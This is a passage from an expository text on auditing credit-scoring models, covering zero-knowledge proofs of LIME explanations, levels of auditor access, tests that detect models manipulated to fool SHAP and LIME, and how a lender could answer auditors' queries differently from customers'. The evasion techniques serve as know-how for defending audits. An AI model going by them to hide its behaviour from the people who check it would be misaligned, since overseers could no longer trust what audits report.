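To make a cryptographic commitment, the lender publishes a short code computed from the model's weights and a random number. The code reveals nothing about the weights, but the lender cannot later produce different weights that match it. A zero-knowledge proof then lets the lender prove a statement about the hidden weights without revealing anything else about them.

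Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, combined the two so that a customer can check a LIME explanation:

1. The lender commits to the model's weights and a secret random number. It also commits to the settings of the explanation or publishes them.
2. The applicant submits her application with a random number of her own. The sum of the two numbers determines the altered copies that LIME uses, so neither side can choose them.
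3. The lender returns a decision, an explanation and a proof.
4. The applicant's software checks the proof. It establishes that the copies came from the agreed numbers, that the committed model produced the outputs, that the copies received the right weights, and that the linear model fits them almost as well as any could.

The researchers tested the system on small neural networks and random forests, using three public datasets, including German Credit. For the networks, with 300 altered copies per explanation, producing a proof took at most about 1.5 minutes and checking it about 0.12 seconds. The proof was about 13 kilobytes. Converting the networks' weights to a format that the proof software accepts lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

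A valid proof covers only one draw of the copies, and another draw may give a different list of reasons. Sixty proofs with new numbers from the applicant would take up to an hour and a half. The auditor should count any run that the lender abandons as a failure, because otherwise the lender could keep asking for new numbers until it liked the result.

A correctly computed explanation can still mislead. The proof shows that the lender followed the agreed settings, but not that those settings suit the question or that LIME's linear model approximates the lender's model well. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that a lender could train a model to make biased decisions while producing harmless-looking explanations, and that their system would not prevent this.

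They suggest proofs of training as a remedy. *ZKBoost* (2026) provides such proofs for XGBoost, showing that a model was trained on a committed dataset with the stated algorithm. With ZkAudit, which the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes, the provider first proves that the committed weights came from the committed data, and can then answer an auditor's questions about either, with a proof for each answer. But the provider still chooses the training data. Luck and colleagues suggest that the people in the data could sign their own records, but they leave an efficient version to future work.

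For language models, *NanoZK* (2026) divides the proof into layers so that an auditor on a limited budget can check only some of them. The provider must commit to the proofs for all layers before learning which ones the auditor will check. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends using full zero-knowledge auditing only for audits on demand because of its cost. A regulator with the legal power to see the model can usually do without zero-knowledge auditing.

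### What each kind of access allows

Even a perfect procedure can test only what the auditor can reach.

| Access | What the auditor can check | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Records of past inputs and decisions | Differences between groups, and which features predict the decisions | How the model would respond to a changed application |
| Queries to the model | SHAP and LIME with the auditor's own settings, and pairs of applications that differ in one feature | Whether the deployed model is giving the answers, and rare behaviour that the queries miss |
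| The model's weights | Gradient methods, internal activity, and reruns of past decisions on the auditor's own computer | How the lender arrived at this model |
| Training data, code and logs | Retraining with new seeds, and whether the lender trained several models and kept a convenient one | Whether the records are genuine and complete |

Access to the weights also prevents the lender from seeing which cases the auditor tests. Query access alone provides weaker evidence for large models. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) points out that sampling cannot efficiently cover the vast range of possible inputs. In practice, developers decide what outsiders may see, and according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), evaluators rarely if ever receive training data or model internals.

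An audit contract should list the items the auditor will receive instead of using common labels such as "grey-box access". *Expanding External Access* uses that term for a partial view of the model's internals, such as the activity of some neurons. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it for logs and system prompts without any of the model's weights. An auditor who expected a partial view of the internals but received logs and system prompts could not run a gradient method.

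The quality of the data matters too. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) simulated audits of two models, one predicting repeat offending and the other healthcare coverage. Anonymizing individual records or reducing their number could greatly increase the error, even though the auditor had only to estimate differences between groups, one of the simplest audit tasks. In an explanation audit, using altered records as background data would also make SHAP compare the applicant with people who do not exist.

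Regulators may have records but no right to query the model. In *Rule of Thumb*, Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026) interpret Article 74 of the EU AI Act as giving authorities access to the training, validation and testing data of high-risk systems, and to the source code in limited circumstances, but not normally the ability to submit new inputs.

### Detecting misleading explanations

SHAP and LIME query the model with artificial inputs, so their explanations can mislead if the model treats those inputs differently from real applications. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2023) describes a check for this that needs only query access and a set of realistic cases.

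For each artificial input, the software finds the most similar realistic cases and compares the model's answers. It measures how far the input is from neighbours that got the same answer and from neighbours that got the other answer:

$$\text{score}=\frac{d_{\text{other}}}{d_{\text{same}}+d_{\text{other}}}$$

Suppose an artificial applicant's approved neighbours are at a distance of 1 and its refused neighbours at 3. The score is 3/4 if the model approves the applicant and 1/4 if it refuses, and the lower score suggests an unusual answer. The software flags the model if artificial inputs get unusual answers much more often than real ones do. It can also discard the artificial inputs with unusual answers, draw replacements and recompute the explanation.

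The researchers tested the check on the COMPAS, German Credit and Communities and Crime datasets. They used five manipulated and three honest models for each explanation method, and with suitable thresholds the check classified every model correctly. For SHAP, any threshold from 0.00 to 0.12 worked. For LIME, only thresholds from 0.11 to 0.12 worked, because one honest model scored 0.11 and two manipulated models scored 0.12. The researchers found these ranges from the same models they tested, so an auditor can't assume the ranges will hold for a new model. The recomputed explanations were usually close to those from the honest models.

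Carmichael and Scheirer did not test a model that misbehaves only occasionally, which would be harder to catch. They also warn that realistic cases can be expensive to collect. A model that was not built to deceive auditors may also give odd answers to odd inputs, so a flag is a reason to investigate but does not prove manipulation.

Another approach scores the explanation without artificial inputs. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025) introduced *AXE*, which tests whether the features that an explanation ranks highest can predict the model's decisions. If the explanation ranks income as the most important factor in a refusal, AXE finds the applicants with the closest incomes and predicts the decision that most of them received. The score is the share of correct predictions across all the cases explained.

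Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, tested AXE on ten manipulated models from the same three datasets. Each model relied on a protected feature, such as race or sex, but was manipulated so that SHAP or LIME would name an irrelevant feature instead. In every test, AXE scored the correct explanation higher (0.955 to 1) than the one naming the irrelevant feature (0.68 to 0.77). Two measures that alter the inputs picked the wrong explanation in three and seven of the ten tests, or half the time overall.

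The test was easy because a single feature determined each model's decisions and the researchers wrote the competing explanations by hand. AXE also gives explanations higher scores for naming features that predict a decision, whether or not the model uses them. If a model uses postcode and postcode closely tracks race, an explanation naming race could score almost as well as one naming postcode. An auditor therefore cannot tell from a high score which of the two the model uses.

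Rule of Thumb, the method that Rawal and colleagues propose for auditors without access to the model, needs only past inputs and outputs. It fits one formula to all the records, in which each known feature adds to or subtracts from the predicted decision:

$$C(x)\approx F\Bigl(G+\sum_{j\in J} f_j(x_j)\Bigr)$$

Here C(x) is the system's output for case x, J is the set of features known to the person predicting that output, G is a starting value, and F converts the total into a probability where necessary. During fitting, the software hides features at random so the formula also works when some are unknown. The explanation is the list of contributions fⱼ(xⱼ). When each contribution is a suitably simple function, the fitting problem has only one best solution, so reruns on the same records should agree closely.

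In ten tests on manipulated credit and criminal-justice models, Rule of Thumb ranked the protected feature first in more than 89% of explanations in every test, and in all explanations in six of the tests. SHAP and LIME ranked it first in at most 5% of explanations in all but one case. These tests cover the same kind of manipulation as the AXE tests, but not falsified records. Falsified records would affect Rule of Thumb directly, so the auditor should obtain some records from a source other than the lender.

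The researchers also repeated an audit that the news organisation The Markup had done of Amazon's product rankings. Outsiders cannot query the ranking system, so auditors usually train a substitute model on collected listings and explain the substitute. Two substitutes with the same 69% accuracy gave different SHAP explanations. Rule of Thumb found that it mattered whether Amazon owned the brand and whether Amazon sold the product. The second feature did not matter in The Markup's substitute. The researchers say their result does not depend on a substitute, but their additive formula also approximates the system and could miss a rule that applies only when two features occur together.

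Another of their experiments shows why an auditor should not use Rule of Thumb alone. They altered a diabetes dataset so that age had no correlation with the disease, then trained a model on it. SHAP and LIME still gave age some importance, while Rule of Thumb gave it almost none. The researchers count Rule of Thumb's result as a success because they wanted to learn about diabetes. An auditor who wants to know whether the model responds to age may find the SHAP result more useful.

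### Knowledge that the audited party lacks

A company that recognises an auditor's queries can answer them differently from its customers' queries. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) asked how far an auditor could prevent this by using a private set of cases whose correct answers she already knows. In their setting, the company receives all the queries at once and knows they come from an auditor. The auditor checks whether two groups get favourable answers at the same rate, and whether the company's answers are close enough to the known correct answers to be plausible.

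The auditor must keep secret which answers it considers plausible. A company that knows this can always choose answers that are both plausible and equal across groups, as long as such answers exist, so a public benchmark offers no protection against gaming.

If the data are secret, the company's best strategy is to change as few answers as possible. Let n be the number of cases, τ the greatest distance from the known answers that the auditor accepts, and δ the distance from the known answers to the nearest set that treats the groups equally. Write r for the ratio δ/τ. If every plausible model is equally likely, the geometry of the problem gives a detection probability of

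$$P=1-\frac{A+B}{W_n},\qquad A=\int_0^{\arccos r}\sin^n t\,dt,\qquad B=r\,(1-r^2)^{(n-1)/2},\qquad W_n=\int_0^{\pi/2}\sin^n t\,dt$$

The published formula subtracts B instead of adding it, which must be an error. With two cases and δ equal to half of τ, it gives a probability of 116%, when the correct value is 6%. The researchers' lower bound on detection, B divided by Wₙ, has the same problem and would be 55% in this example.

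The corrected formula still supports the paper's main conclusions. Detection becomes more likely when the auditor can set a tight limit on plausible answers and when equal treatment would require larger changes to the known answers. If the known answers already treat the groups equally, δ is zero and the auditor cannot detect anything this way. When δ is a tenth of τ, the probability of detection is about 20% for 100 cases, 83% for 500 and 98% for 1,000.

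Those figures are probably too optimistic for real audits. When there are many cases, treating all plausible models as equally likely places almost all of them near the limit of what the auditor would accept, so the auditor can detect even a small change. Real models may be further from that limit. In experiments with US census data on employment and photographs of celebrities, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues found that a company could often hide a gap of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups. As they increased the number of cases from 100 to 5,000, the hidden gap shrank to zero only for the task of recognising whether someone was smiling. Some of it remained for the three other combinations of task and model.

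The researchers say that an auditor would ideally have the company's real, unaltered answers, but that this is unrealistic. Credit audits can come closer to this ideal, because applicants have their own decision letters. If a lender changes 5% of its answers for the auditor, an auditor who checks those answers against 60 randomly chosen letters would find at least one change 95% of the time. The letters have to come from the same version of the model, and the auditor needs the exact data that each applicant submitted.

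### A plan for auditing a credit model

Suppose a regulator suspects that a lender's refusal notices do not give the real main reasons. The model has ten features, and one version of it refused 20,000 people last quarter. An audit could proceed as follows:

1. The auditor writes down the claim, which is that the four reasons on each notice were the model's four main reasons. The method is marginal SHAP on the predicted probability of default, with all 1,024 groups of features. The lender has to name the comparison group that it used for its notices, in this case last year's 400,000 applicants, so that it cannot choose another one later.
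2. The auditor sets the decision rule. A reason is confirmed if it makes the top four in at least 59 of 60 runs and contradicted if it does so in at most one. Anything in between is unsettled.
3. The lender hands over the model file, the decision log and the comparison data, and the auditor records a checksum for each. The lender also commits to a random number. Only then does the auditor reveal a second number, and the sum becomes the seed for every later draw. This also protects the lender from an auditor who might choose cases to make it look bad.
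4. The seed selects 300 refusals and 60 background samples of 400 rows each. The auditor reruns the 300 decisions and another 60 that applicants supplied from their own letters. The letters come from volunteers, so they are not a random sample, but the lender could not have edited them. Any mismatch has to be explained before the audit continues.
5. The auditor computes 18,000 explanations and keeps them all. At the speed of Hwang and colleagues' neural network, and if running time grows in proportion to the number of rows, this takes about 200 hours on one graphics processor or about a day on eight. For unsettled reasons, the auditor also averages the 60 runs. Because SHAP averages over the background rows, this gives the same result as one run with all 24,000 sampled rows.
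6. The auditor applies Carmichael and Scheirer's check to the SHAP queries, fits Rule of Thumb to the decision log, and compares the AXE scores of the lender's reasons with those of the audit's own. These methods measure different things, so a disagreement is a lead to follow. The auditor follows it by changing the disputed feature in real applications and rerunning the model.
7. The auditor publishes the stability report with every run. Each month, the auditor draws new decisions and checks them against the audited file, and a new version of the model requires a new audit.

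Suppose 12 of the 300 notices contain a contradicted reason and another 33 an unsettled one. The auditor can report that about 4% of the quarter's notices gave a wrong main reason, with a 95% margin of roughly 2% to 7%, and that a further 11% were unsettled after the runs. The lender can't replace these figures with those from a more favourable run, because it fixed the model and the comparison group before anyone knew which cases or background rows the seed would select.
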